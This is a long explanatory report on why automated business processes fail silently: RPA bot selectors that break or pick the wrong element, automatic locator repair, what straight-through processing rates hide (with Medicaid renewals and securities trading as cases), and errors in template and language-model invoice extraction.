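| A new column, "Credit limit", appears before the balance | Dahl's credit limit, €5,000 | Asks Dahl for €5,000 |

When a page changes and nothing on it fits a bot's description of a button, the selector for that button raises an error. A selector for the second cell in a table's third row will almost always find something, because nearly every table has such a cell, even if that cell now holds different data.

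The developer could instead have the bot look for the row that contains the name "Dahl". That selector would still work after Costa was added, and the bot would stop if the website changed the name to "Dahl Ltd". But if a second customer called Dahl joined, the bot might read the wrong row. Selenium, a widely used tool for controlling web browsers, takes the first match on the page by default (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, *Who's to Blame?*, 2025). A customer number would be safer than a name.

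Real websites change in the same ways. Kluge and Stocco (2025), in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*, show that a selector for the second item in the top bar of Zoom's home page found a link for calling the company in September 2022, but found the "Support" button by January 2023. Stocco and colleagues give a similar example from AddressBook, a contact manager, in which a script that located a field by its position would type a person's company name into the nickname field after an upgrade.

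A selector can also pick the wrong element on a page that nobody has redesigned. On the travel website Agoda, a customer chooses each child's age from a separate menu. Zhang and colleagues describe a script that looks for "7 years old" in the second child's menu but finds it in the first child's menu, which is still closing. The first menu then disappears and the click fails with an error. The failure depends on fractions of a second, so it may not recur when someone tries to reproduce it.

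### A hospital and a business supplier

Wornow and colleagues interviewed managers who had led RPA projects and described two of the projects in detail. In one, a hospital wanted to automate parts of its billing, which includes checking patients' insurance and processing claims. Someone had to map each task by hand and code it as a set of actions that would always be right, which required a lot of discussion with the RPA vendor. Development and deployment took about 18 months and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

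The finished bot handled two narrow tasks, for one insurer and one department, and saved about a fifth of one full-time job. Quarterly updates to the patient record system and constant changes to insurers' websites broke it. The hospital eventually built an API for the bot to make it more reliable. It also paid the vendor to oversee the bot, but billing managers still reviewed the output by hand.

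The other project was a bot for one invoice-processing task at a large company that sells to other businesses. The company paid the vendor $150,000 and outside consultants $100,000, and three employees helped connect the bot to existing systems. Deployment took over 12 months. The bot was 60 percent accurate at first, and it took another six months of work to reach 95 percent.

Five employees working with the bot could then do work that had taken 20. But a wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so two employees monitored the bot continuously, correcting faults, adding new input formats and inspecting the results. (Wornow and colleagues do not say whether these two were among the five.) An outside firm also reviewed batches by hand.

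Neither organisation extended RPA to further tasks. At the company, only about half of the tasks that managers wanted to automate seemed feasible.

Both accounts rest on interviews, and the account of the company rests on an interview with just one manager. Wornow and colleagues propose a rival system based on language models, so they had a reason to choose cases that show RPA's weaknesses. But they report that the company's bot replaced the work of 15 people, which counts against their argument and makes the account more credible.

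The accuracy figures don't separate cases where the bot stopped from cases where it entered wrong data. The company paid people to inspect finished invoices, which suggests it didn't expect the bot to flag every error.

### How often do such scripts break?

Good figures for RPA bots in general are scarce, but researchers have studied the scripts that developers use to test websites much more carefully. Like a bot, a test script clicks, types and reads, and it finds page elements with selectors, which testers call locators. But developers usually test their own websites, while many bots work on other people's. A test also compares the page with an expected result, so it is more likely than a bot to stop after a wrong step.

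Hammoudi recorded tests for eight web programs and ran them on 453 successive versions. She repaired each test that broke and ran it again, because one repair often revealed another fault further on. She found 1,065 breakages. Locators, which tests use to find elements on a page, caused 73.6 percent of them, according to *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026). In one case, the developers of a website-building program changed the id of a text field from "user_name" to "AdminUsername". The other causes were input values that were no longer valid, pages that reloaded differently, changed session times, and pop-up boxes.

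Zhang and colleagues built tests for 120 live websites from recordings of people doing everyday tasks, such as booking travel. The recordings dated from mid-2023, and the longest one for each site became its test. All 120 tests failed when run in late 2024. The researchers repaired each test until it passed at least twice, then ran them all again about six months later, and 98 (81.7 percent) failed. Small page changes that seemed to be side effects of other work caused 50 of these failures, poorly chosen locators caused 24, and changes to the steps of the task caused 12.

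Stocco and colleagues ran 2,672 tests from successive releases of four open-source programs, each on the next release, and only 12 percent broke, a far smaller share than Zhang and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues' figure is higher partly because they deliberately chose long tests, which have more steps that can fail, and left half a year for the websites to change. Their figure is probably too high for a short script on a stable internal system, but it may be a fair guide to a long script on a busy public website, which is closer to what the hospital's bot faced.

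These studies mostly count visible failures. Among the 733 locator breakages that Stocco and colleagues recorded, the locator found nothing in 695 and the wrong element in 38. In about a third of those 38 cases, the test ran at least one more step before stopping, so the error message pointed to the wrong line. Stocco and colleagues observed no test that picked the wrong element and ran to the end. However, they looked for breakages by running the tests, and by their definition someone can detect a silent breakage only by checking what the test did.

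Santos de Moura and colleagues' method has the same limit. They searched 359 open-source projects and found 9,572 cases where a developer had replaced a locator. In four projects whose old versions they could rebuild, they tested 580 of these changes by restoring the old locator and running the test. The test failed in 449 cases, which they counted as breaks, and passed in the other 131, which they classed as precautionary changes. Those 131 would include any case where the old locator found the wrong element but the test still passed.

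*UFO2* (2025), another proposal for replacing conventional RPA, says that reordered buttons or relabelled menus can "silently break" a script. The Zoom and AddressBook examples show that this can happen, but none of these studies measures how often it happens to deployed bots.

Scripts that extract data from websites, such as competitors' prices, depend on the same selectors and often have no expected result to compare with. *Erratum* (2021) extends the repair of broken locators from tests to web automation scripts in general, but somebody first has to notice the break. One way is to compare the new data with earlier data, which would expose a price column that suddenly contained dates or nothing at all. It might miss credit limits extracted in place of balances, because both are amounts in euros.

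### What auditors found in US agencies

US government auditors have examined several RPA programmes, mainly to check their costs, benefits and security. *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), from the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), is the most detailed account. The department reported 14 bots in use, saving 13,644 working hours a year. The auditors asked the offices that were supposed to use them and found seven in use, saving about 1,015 hours.

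HUD's system could collect every bot's logs in one place, but it was not storing them, and neither HUD officials nor the contractor who administered the system knew. The technology office was also unaware that at least two bots did not work and that another was doing live work in an environment meant only for testing. One bot reportedly gave inaccurate results, and its user was thinking of going back to manual processing. HUD had no central record of error rates or failed runs that could have revealed similar problems in other bots. When HUD stopped funding its main RPA contract in March 2022, its own staff could not properly maintain the bots if they stopped working.

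The General Services Administration (GSA) manages federal buildings and purchasing. Its Office of Inspector General warned in *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) that a bot's logic and processing errors can be difficult to identify "before serious damage is done". GSA had not followed its own requirements for checking that bots ran securely and properly, and the programme's managers responded by removing or changing those requirements. An earlier audit by the same office had found too little evidence for GSA's statement that more than 70 bots reclaimed over 240,000 working hours a year.

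The audits show that a large organisation can lose track of whether its bots are running, which is easier to check than whether their results are right. They do not give a rate of wrong results.

### Interface contracts, better selectors and monitoring

An API usually comes with an interface contract, which is an agreement about which names, formats and meanings the system's owner will keep stable. If the sales website had an API command that returned the balance for a given customer number, its designers could rearrange the page without affecting the bot. The hospital eventually chose to use an API, although much of the reason for using an RPA bot is that it doesn't need one.

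Developers can also, with less work, give each button and field on the page a hidden label, often called data-testid, that exists only so that scripts can find it. Zhang and colleagues recommend making such labels mandatory, but they also found that developers had changed or removed some of them, along with ordinary ids, during unrelated work. The labels help only if the website's developers commit to keeping them unchanged, and an insurer has little reason to do that for a hospital's bot.

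Without a contract, the bot's developer can still choose selectors that are less likely to break. Kluge and Stocco cite an industrial study of four test suites in which repairs for one release took 0.6 hours with id locators and 3.05 hours with XPath locators. That saving in repair time is useful, but it applies only to faults that somebody has already found.

*Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) suggests monitoring how much a bot's processing time varies between similar cases. This can help an organisation with more than a hundred bots decide which ones need attention. It would detect a bot that keeps waiting for a missing button, but not the bot that reads Costa's balance instead of Dahl's, because that error doesn't change the processing time.

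### Repairs that choose the wrong element

Automatic repair tools try to find the missing element on the new page so that the script can continue. A well-known method is Similo, from *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (2022). It stores 14 properties of the element while the script still works, including its type, text, position and neighbouring text. It then gives every element on the new page a score:

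score(T, C) = Σ wᵢ × similarity(Tᵢ, Cᵢ)

Here T is the old element, C is a candidate on the new page, and i indexes the properties. Each similarity lies between 0 and 1. The weight wᵢ is 1.5 for properties that tend to be stable, such as the type, id and visible text, and 0.5 for most others. Similo chooses the candidate with the highest score.

On Zoom's old home page, the "Join" button was technically a link. The redesign made it a true button, so it lost all 1.5 points for type. The nearby "Sign Up Free" button was still a link, and its shape, position and surroundings were similar to those of the old "Join" button. It lost at most 1.5 points for its different text, and Similo chose "Sign Up Free" instead of "Join".

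Kluge and Stocco tested Similo on elements whose usual locators no longer worked:

| Time between versions of the page | Elements with broken locators | Correct element found | Other element returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2,012 | 1,926 (95.8%) | 86 |
| 12 to 60 months | 510 | 406 (79.6%) | 104 |

They raised the four-month result to 98.8 percent by adjusting the properties and weights. All the pages in that test were home pages, which have fewer tables and forms than the pages a business bot typically uses. Some of the errors may be harmless, because clicking the text inside a button has the same effect as clicking the button.

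Similo always returns an element, even when the best match is poor. Without repair, most of the 2,012 broken locators would probably have stopped a script, since locators usually break by finding nothing. With repair, nearly all the scripts continue correctly, but up to 86 continue with the wrong element and no error. Kluge and Stocco calculate that a developer would need to repair only 4 in 100 breakages by hand, but this assumes the developer knows which 4 they are. In a test, a later step may fail and reveal the mistake, though far from its cause. However, if a bot clicks "Approve" instead of "Archive", there may be no later step that fails.

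A repair tool can decline to make a repair when its best match scores low, and Kluge and Stocco's software can issue a warning in that case. Raising the threshold stops more mistakes but also sends more correct repairs to a person for checking. Because the score measures only resemblance, the wrong row of a customer table can still score high when it is next to the right one, since neighbouring rows are almost identical.

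Stocco and colleagues' repair tool, Vista, also checks locators that appear to work. It saves a picture of each element during a successful run and later compares that picture with the element the locator finds. Vista correctly repaired 81 percent of the 733 breakages, including most of those where the locator had found the wrong element. An older method called WATER, which examines only the page's code, repaired 57 percent and caught none of the wrong elements, because it looked for a replacement only when something had visibly failed. Vista's pictures would help with a button that had moved, but not with the reminder letters, where the correct balance changes from month to month.

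Language models can repair more types of fault, including outdated dates and changed steps. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the code, the error message and a labelled screenshot for each of their 98 broken tests, and it repaired 81. Newer models would probably repair more. But o3 could suggest up to five corrections, and a repair counted as successful if any of them got the test past the step where it had failed, which can happen even when the script clicks the wrong button.

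Automatic repair is therefore much safer if the bot has a separate way to check the result. In the example, the bot could read the customer number from the same row as the balance and compare it with the number on Dahl's account before writing the letter. If the repair had picked Costa's row, the numbers would differ, and the bot could put the case in a queue for a person. A repair that picked the credit limit in Dahl's row would still pass this check, so the bot would also have to confirm that the column heading is "Balance".

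## What do straight-through processing rates measure, and what do they miss?

Managers often judge an automated process by its straight-through processing (STP) rate, the share of cases it completes without human handling. If 9,000 of 10,000 invoices go from arrival to payment without a clerk opening them, the rate is 90 percent.

### How a case passes or stops

A typical program for paying suppliers takes each invoice through these steps:

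1. **Validation:** It checks that the invoice has a date, an amount and a known supplier.
2. **Matching:** It finds the purchase order and the delivery record and compares quantities and prices, usually with a small tolerance such as 2 percent.
3. **Completion:** If everything agrees, it books the invoice and schedules the payment.
4. **Exception queue:** If any check fails, it sets the invoice aside for a clerk, with a reason such as "price differs from order".

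Matching is a stronger check than validation because it uses a second record. A €1,250 invoice that the program misread as €1.25 would pass validation but fail matching against an order for €1,250. But if a buyer typed the wrong price into the order and the supplier billed that price, the two records would agree and the company would pay the wrong amount. An overcharge of 1 percent would also pass because it is within the tolerance.

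Both of these payments raise the STP rate, which counts cases completed without human involvement, whether or not the result was correct. A correct invoice lowers the rate if a clerk opens it and approves it unchanged. Automatic refusals, including wrong ones, can also raise the rate, as when a health insurer counts every claim that its software decides alone.

### A higher rate with more errors

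Suppose a process handles 10,000 cases, completes 90 percent of them without human intervention, and gets 0.5 percent of those wrong. A manager then loosens the matching rules so that 500 more cases pass. These cases used to fail a check, so they are riskier than the rest, and the process gets a tenth of them wrong.

| | Original rules | Looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched cases (STP rate) | 9,000 (90%) | 9,500 (95%) |
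| Cases in the exception queue | 1,000 | 500 |
| Silent errors | 45 | 95 |
| Errors among untouched cases | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The manager can report a higher rate and a queue half as long. Neither figure shows that the number of silent errors has more than doubled. Even measuring errors among all untouched cases would show only a rise from 0.5 to 1 percent, although the error rate is 10 percent among the cases that the new rules let through.

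The change may still be worthwhile. If a clerk's review costs €5 and always gives the right answer, the company saves €2,500 and accepts 50 more errors, so it gains as long as an average error costs less than €50. If clerks would have got 20 of the 500 cases wrong themselves, the change adds only 30 errors and the limit rises to about €83. The STP rate doesn't include the cost of a review, the cost of an error, or the number of errors made with and without review.

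### Coverage and error in systems that can abstain

Researchers who study programs that may decline to answer describe the same trade-off. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of cases a program accepts, and risk as its average loss on those cases. The STP rate measures coverage. If each error counts as a loss of one, risk is the error rate among untouched cases.

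*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues for comparing systems by generalized risk, the share of all cases that end as silent failures:

generalized risk = coverage × risk among accepted cases

In the example, this rises from 45 errors per 10,000 cases (0.90 × 0.5%) to 95 (0.95 × 1.0%).

Chow's rule, a standard method for deciding when to abstain, accepts a case only if its chance of error is low enough, given the costs. If a review costs €5 and an error costs €50, the program should accept a case if that chance is below 10 percent. The chance is difficult to estimate for each case, because handwritten rules usually give only a pass or a fail, and a language model's stated confidence can be a poor guide.

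Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, measured the trade-off at the Singapore bank OCBC, using models that read values such as amounts and dates from public document collections. They built a separate program to estimate whether each value was correct. On real invoices, it could approve 28.1 percent of values automatically if at most 5 percent of the approved values could be wrong, 49.4 percent with a 10 percent limit, and 66.5 percent with a 20 percent limit. Using the models' own confidence signals, the bank could have approved 0.1 to 7 percent of values at the 10 percent limit, depending on the documents and the model.

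These are shares of individual values, and a rate for whole documents would be lower. If an invoice has ten values and each passes 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 60 percent of invoices pass without a person checking anything, and a software vendor could truthfully advertise either number.

### Three rates for the same trades

US securities trading has some of the best-documented figures on straight-through processing (STP), because regulators require an annual report on it from the company that matches trades. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) runs much of the system that completes trades after buyers and sellers agree on them. Its *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”) Annual Report* for 2025 defines STP as automating the whole process from the trade to settlement "without manual intervention", and an exception as a trade for which the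 system finds no match.

The report has no single STP rate. After a trade, the broker sends a confirmation of the details, and the investment manager or its custodian bank affirms that they are right. DTCC counts the share affirmed by 9 p.m. on the day of the trade:

| Type of affirmation | Affirmed by 9 p.m., 2025 average |
|---|---|
| Automatic, when the two sides' records match | 99.55% |
| Manual | about 89% |
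| All trades | nearly 96% |

Other measures in the report give a very different impression. Brokers typed fewer than 0.15 percent of confirmations into the matching system by hand, so by that measure the process is almost fully automatic. But only 53 percent of the eligible volume went through DTCC's main automatic affirmation service.

The affirmation rate measures whether two firms agreed in time. Agreement is good evidence that the details are correct, because each firm has its own record and its own money at stake. The evidence is weaker when both records draw on the same source. A DTCC database fills in the payment and delivery instructions for about 98 percent of brokers' block trades. If a stored instruction were out of date, the two firms' records could match and still be wrong. The trade might then fail at settlement, which both firms would notice. DTCC says such failures have stayed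 at about the same level since US trades began settling a day sooner in 2024.

In December 2025, DTCC also began issuing warnings for trades that did not state where they would settle, and it planned to reject such trades from September 2026. At the end of 2025, only 55 percent of clients always supplied this information. Rejecting incomplete trades may lower the STP rate for a while, even though it improves the data.

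### Automatic Medicaid renewals

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. States run it under federal rules and generally check once a year whether each person still qualifies. They must first try to confirm this from data they already hold, such as wage records, without contacting the person. The *ex parte* rate, the share of people whose coverage they renew this way, is in effect an STP rate.

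If the data are not enough, the state sends a renewal form. In an accounts department a clerk handles the exception, but here the enrollee has to do much of the work. People who do not return the form lose their coverage for "procedural reasons", even if they qualify.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, states received extra federal money on condition that they kept everyone enrolled in Medicaid. That condition ended in March 2023, and states began to remove people again. The US Digital Service, a federal team of technology specialists, was helping several states with their eligibility systems when it found that many of the systems checked the eligibility of households instead of individuals.

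Children can qualify for Medicaid at higher family incomes than adults, so a mother may earn too much while her son still qualifies. A correct program renews the son automatically and sends a form about the mother. The faulty programs held back the whole household if one member failed a check. USDS's *Individual/household determinations* explains that some also applied the adults' income limit to the children. If the mother doesn't return the form, perhaps because she knows she no longer qualifies, her son loses his insurance even though the state had the information to renew it.

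The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for Medicaid, told every state on 30 August 2023 to look for the fault. Three weeks later, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) reported that 30 states had it and that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. The final numbers in *Federal Oversight of State Eligibility Redeterminations Should Reflect Lessons Learned after COVID-19* (2024), from Congress's audit office, GAO, were slightly lower, at 29 states and about 420,000 people. One of the 29 states corrected its system before anyone lost coverage, and the other 28 had reinstated everyone affected by January 2024.

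The programs in at least some states worked as officials intended. Illinois had programmed its system to check households because it had not understood federal guidance to require a separate check for each person. State Medicaid directors told Axios (*Medicaid coverage will be restored for 500K after state reviews*, 2023) that the problem had essentially blindsided them, and their association said CMS had not made the requirement clear before renewals restarted. GAO describes the requirement as long-standing, and more than 20 states did not have the fault, but CMS had also failed to notice the error in the states that did.

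These mistakes were among the exceptions, so an auditor who sampled the automatic renewals would have missed them. The affected renewals should have been automatic and weren't. The fault lowered the *ex parte* rate, but a low rate can also mean that a state is careful or has poor data. In the state's records, each lost case had an ordinary explanation, an unreturned form.

In California, a defect instead kept about 175,000 people enrolled after they no longer qualified. People who keep their insurance by mistake have little reason to report it. In Texas, by contrast, outside groups alerted CMS to possible wrongful removals, and CMS found that system errors had removed about 100,000 eligible people. The system had failed to account for some returned forms and miscalculated how long some women's coverage lasted after childbirth.

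### What the renewal rate shows now

The National Association of Medicaid Directors puts the national *ex parte* rate at about 30 percent in spring 2023 and over 55 percent by the end of the period of catching up on renewals. It credits better data connections and more automation. CMS's *May 2026* (2026), a monthly snapshot, gives these outcomes for the 5.7 million people due for renewal that month:

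| Outcome | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Renewed automatically | 48% |
| Renewed with a form | 20% |
| Removed for procedural reasons | 15% |
| Removed because the form showed they did not qualify | 5% |
| Still pending at the end of the month | 13% |

(The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.) State rates of automatic renewal ranged from 7 to 82 percent. Differences in how states count renewals may explain part of this range. CMS warns that states that check their data again after sending a form may report the renewal as form-based, even if they used the data to decide it.

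A rate can also change sharply when the rules change. During the catch-up period, CMS waivers let states use simpler evidence. For example, states could renew people who had already qualified for food aid, or rely on a person's last known income if it had been very low and electronic sources returned nothing. Several of these waivers expired on 30 June 2025. States could adopt some of them permanently, but California and New Hampshire did not continue most of them. The *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026), from Georgetown CCF, a university centre that studies health coverage for families, reports that California's automatic rate fell from 78.0 to 35.7 percent in one quarter and New Hampshire's from 74.4 to 26.8 percent.

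California's overall renewal rate also fell, from 90.8 to 69.2 percent. Some of the people the state removed may no longer have qualified, and the looser rules may have kept them enrolled by mistake. But paperwork accounted for 82.4 percent of removals, up from 65.2 percent, so the state removed many people without finding them ineligible. The published rates can't show which rules led to fewer mistakes; the state would have to investigate a random sample of people it had renewed and people it had removed.

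The queue is also growing. Georgetown CCF reports that in the median state, the share of renewals still pending at the end of the month rose from 4.3 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 7.0 percent in the first quarter of 2026. A 2025 law will require many adults to renew every six months instead of every year. If the automatic renewal rate stays the same, those adults will generate twice as many exceptions each year.

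### The people who work the queue

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation can make the remaining human work harder, focusing on industrial plants with some examples from aircraft. Designers leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and often little support for doing them.

Bainbridge argued that people keep their skills through practice, and automation removes most of the practice. An experienced operator who has only watched a machine for months may perform like a beginner. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal. She suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely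 need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Experiments have shown that even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. This limit applies to employees who monitor a bot that is nearly always right, such as the two at the invoice-processing company. An automatic alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

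Clerks have hours or days for a case, while plant operators have seconds, and clerks can ask a colleague. The loss of practice still seems likely to affect them. In the example above, the looser rules leave clerks with 500 difficult cases and no ordinary ones, so a new clerk has little chance to learn what an ordinary case looks like. Medicaid offices had a similar problem after the pandemic, though a long pause and staff turnover caused it, not automation. Officials told GAO that many of the staff checking eligibility had never done it before.

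More direct evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI aid. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent for colonoscopies they did without the aid. Patients and workloads may also have changed, so loss of skill may not explain the whole drop.

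People may also defer to the system. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this in 1999 with a simulated flying task. Participants with a usually reliable automated aid missed more events than those without one, because they overlooked events the aid failed to report. Some also followed its wrong advice when other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. A clerk who sees the program's proposed answer beside each exception is in a similar position, and may approve a wrong answer he would not have given himself.

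Calculations of automation's benefits often leave this out. *KIEval* (2025), which proposes a way to score document-reading software at different automation rates, assumes that people correct every error they review.

### What to report beside the rate

An organisation that publishes an STP rate should define what counts as a case and which stages of the process the rate covers. It should also report:

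- the error rate in a random sample of untouched cases, with the size of the sample
- the same rate for cases that passed only because of a recent rule change
- the size and age of the exception queue, and how its cases ended
- how often reviewers approve wrong answers and change correct ones
- how many results the organisation later reversed after a complaint or appeal

A small random sample can miss errors entirely. If 45 of 9,000 untouched cases are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain no errors about one time in five. Sampling newly accepted cases separately finds errors with far fewer checks. A sample of 50 from the 500 cases accepted under the looser rules would contain about five errors.

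*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends measuring reviewers' mistakes, partly by giving them cases with known machine errors, and counting the cases that remain unresolved. It also warns against relaxing the threshold for automatic approval after seeing the test results. If no threshold meets the limits set in advance, the system should not process cases without human review.

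Checking only the cases that software flags is not enough. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the use of AI to flag cases for review in US food aid. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone. With ordinary reviews of unflagged cases as well, which could find types of error the AI could not detect, 25 reached it.

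The sample also has to be recent. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) considers banks that learn only weeks later whether a payment was fraudulent. He proves that the data a bank has at any moment can't by themselves establish a limit on the current error rate of its automatic decisions, because the outcomes still unknown could all be good or all be bad. To establish one, the bank also needs random audits of cases it would otherwise automate and an assumption about how fast the error rate can change.

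Such audits take up some of the time that automation saves, though they can give staff practice on ordinary cases if staff review them without seeing the program's answer. In one of Deng's tests, which used real transactions and simulated audits, the system automated 84.4 percent of cases, leaving 15.6 percent for people. Audits raised people's workload to 24.1 percent of all cases.

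## How do template-based and language-model document extraction fail?

Before a program can match an invoice with an order, it needs the invoice's values as data. Many suppliers send only a PDF or a scan, so document extraction software has to find the invoice number, dates and amounts on the page. Older systems use a hand-made template for each layout. Newer ones give the page to a language model, which needs no template but sometimes returns a value that isn't on the page.

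### Extraction with a template

A template describes one supplier's invoice. A typical system uses it in four steps:

1. It looks for something that identifies the supplier, such as a tax number or a logo, and selects that supplier's template.
2. It finds each field, either in a fixed zone (a rectangle at set coordinates) or next to an anchor word such as "Due date".
3. If the page is a scan, optical character recognition (OCR) converts the picture of the text into characters.
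4. It compares the text with a pattern, for example digits followed by a decimal point and two more digits, and rejects text that does not fit.

The first and last steps can fail visibly, because an unknown supplier has no template and a word in place of an amount does not fit the pattern. A fixed zone, like a bot's selector for the second cell in the third row, is riskier because it nearly always returns something. If it returns a different amount from the one intended, that amount still fits the pattern.

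*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) states that template-based systems work well on highly standardised documents but fail when layouts vary. Invoice layouts often vary because each supplier designs its own.

### Extraction with a schema

A schema is a list of the fields to extract, each with a name, a type and usually a description. The developer sends it with the document to a language model, or to a vision-language model, which accepts an image of the page. The model returns the list with values filled in. One schema can work for every supplier's documents because it describes what each value means instead of where it appears on the page.

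People still write rules in the schema. Jin and colleagues told their models that the gross total includes tax and the net total does not, and that any field missing from the page should be left out. Someone also had to foresee that a page might show only one total, and write a rule telling the model to use it for both the gross amount and the amount due.

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing text that is likely given the page and what it has already written. If the schema requires a due date, a date is a likely continuation even when the invoice has none. Kumar (2026) calls this completion pressure in *Beyond Logprobs*.

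### One invoice, four changes

Suppose a supplier's invoice shows a net amount of €1,000.00, tax of €190.00 and a total of €1,190.00. It is dated 3 March and due on 2 April. The template reads the total from a fixed zone and finds the other fields by anchor words. These are likely results after four separate changes:

| Change | Template | Language model | Check that catches the error |
|---|---|---|---|
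| A new line of text pushes the amounts down one row | Neighbouring field: €190.00, the tax | Correct: €1,190.00 | Net plus tax does not equal €190 |
| A new supplier labels the net amount "Total" and the gross amount "Payable" | Blank: no template for this supplier | Correct, or neighbouring field: €1,000.00 | Net plus tax does not equal €1,000 |
| The supplier leaves out the due date | Blank: no anchor word | Blank, or invented: 2 April, from the usual 30 days | The date appears nowhere on the page |
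| A stamp covers the last digit before the decimal point in the total | Blank, or a misread digit: €1,198.00 | Correct by inference, or invented: €1,196.00 | Net plus tax does not equal the total |

The template is certain to be right only about the missing due date. For the new supplier, it returns a blank that a person can fill in. Its one certain silent error comes from the smallest change, a line of text added to a familiar invoice. The language model may get all four cases right, but when it is wrong, it returns a plausible value.

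The arithmetic check can also fail on the stamped total. A model that cannot read the covered digit may calculate the total by adding the net amount and the tax, and the check then compares that sum with itself. If the actual total was €1,195.00 because of a €5 charge that the schema doesn't list, the model could return €1,190.00 and pass the check.

### Known layouts and new ones

Gómez and Sánchez compared language models with an older method on synthetic Spanish electricity invoices, which a program had generated from the layouts of real companies. The older method was a trained classifier, not a set of hand-made zones, but it too had learned particular layouts. Precision here is the share of returned values that were correct:

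| Method | Precision on layouts used in training | Precision on new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (2024) | 91.86% | 67.20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not applicable | 95.24% |
| Mistral-small | not applicable | 91.50% |

The two models, both now old, had three worked examples in their instructions, all from layouts unlike those in the test. Without examples, precision across all six layouts was 81.27 percent for Gemini and 76.59 percent for Mistral. The comparison with the classifier is not exact because the models were not tested on its new layout, but a gap of more than 24 points is too large to dismiss.

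Recent benchmarks mostly give a model a schema and no training on the layouts, so in that sense every layout is new. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIKIE-BENCH*, tested 15 models on receipts, invoices, forms and other short documents. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, tested 14 systems on 370 business documents with 4,869 pages in total. They work for LlamaIndex, whose own product came first with 95.6 percent. The scores vary enormously, even among Google's models alone:

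| Test | Documents | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Real invoices | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.8% |
| Ji and colleagues | Commercial documents, some from the same invoice collection | Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9% |
| Ji and colleagues | Generated English invoices | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Supply-chain and similar documents | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Documents of more than 50 pages | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.9% |

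(The first score is the share of correct values. The others are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of wanted values that the model found.)

Better models explain only part of this range. Ji and colleagues removed the field descriptions, so a model had to guess what each field meant from its name, and they counted a value as wrong if one character differed. For their real documents, Zhang and colleagues instead rewrote ambiguous descriptions that had made several systems disagree, until the systems agreed. A company that writes a vague schema should therefore expect results closer to the lower scores.

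The low score on long documents comes mainly from missing records. The models read the values on a page correctly but stopped before the end of a long list. On tables of more than a thousand rows, every model that extracted the data in a single call scored below 10 percent. A shortened list is still valid output, so the failure resembles the loss of COVID-19 records at the row limit. Counting the rows would reveal the missing records. Systems that worked through a document in stages did much better. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which could write and run its own programs, scored 87.8 percent on those tables.

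Average accuracy across all suppliers can hide failures on new layouts, because a few large suppliers may send most of the invoices. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) recommends reporting accuracy separately for suppliers whose templates the system has not seen.

### Missing and illegible values

Zhang and colleagues say the typical failure on dense forms is to invent a value for a blank field, even though their task requires an explicit "null" there. *PhantomFill* (2026), which collected more than 4,500 model outputs, also concludes that models invent an answer when the form requires one. In Ji and colleagues' tests on medical documents, some models replaced blacked-out personal names with plausible ones.

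Some wrong values are misread or taken from the wrong place rather than invented. Ji and colleagues also describe a model that read a tax of 2.32 as 4.32, one that took an address from a neighbouring line, and one that returned the net total as the gross amount. The last two values were on the page, so searching the page would find them.

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle characters they cannot read, using identity cards, receipts and invoices that were partly blurred or covered. A correct answer had to include the characters that a person could still make out and leave a space for the rest. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, GPT-4o averaged 30.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0. These scores probably exaggerate the problem. GPT-4o scored lower on the clear characters (22.8) than on the unclear ones (36.1), which suggests that it struggled with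 the unusual answer format as well as the images.

He and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to mark unclear characters and leave out unreadable ones. Its score rose from 21.5 to 58.1, while its results on ordinary documents hardly changed. Training can therefore remove at least some of the guessing.

Learned language patterns make such guesses convincing. A model can often restore a smudged letter correctly by using how words and addresses usually continue, but *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that the same patterns can become a liability on badly degraded pages. They help least with account numbers, because the surrounding digits give almost no information about the missing one.

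### Xerox scanners that changed the numbers

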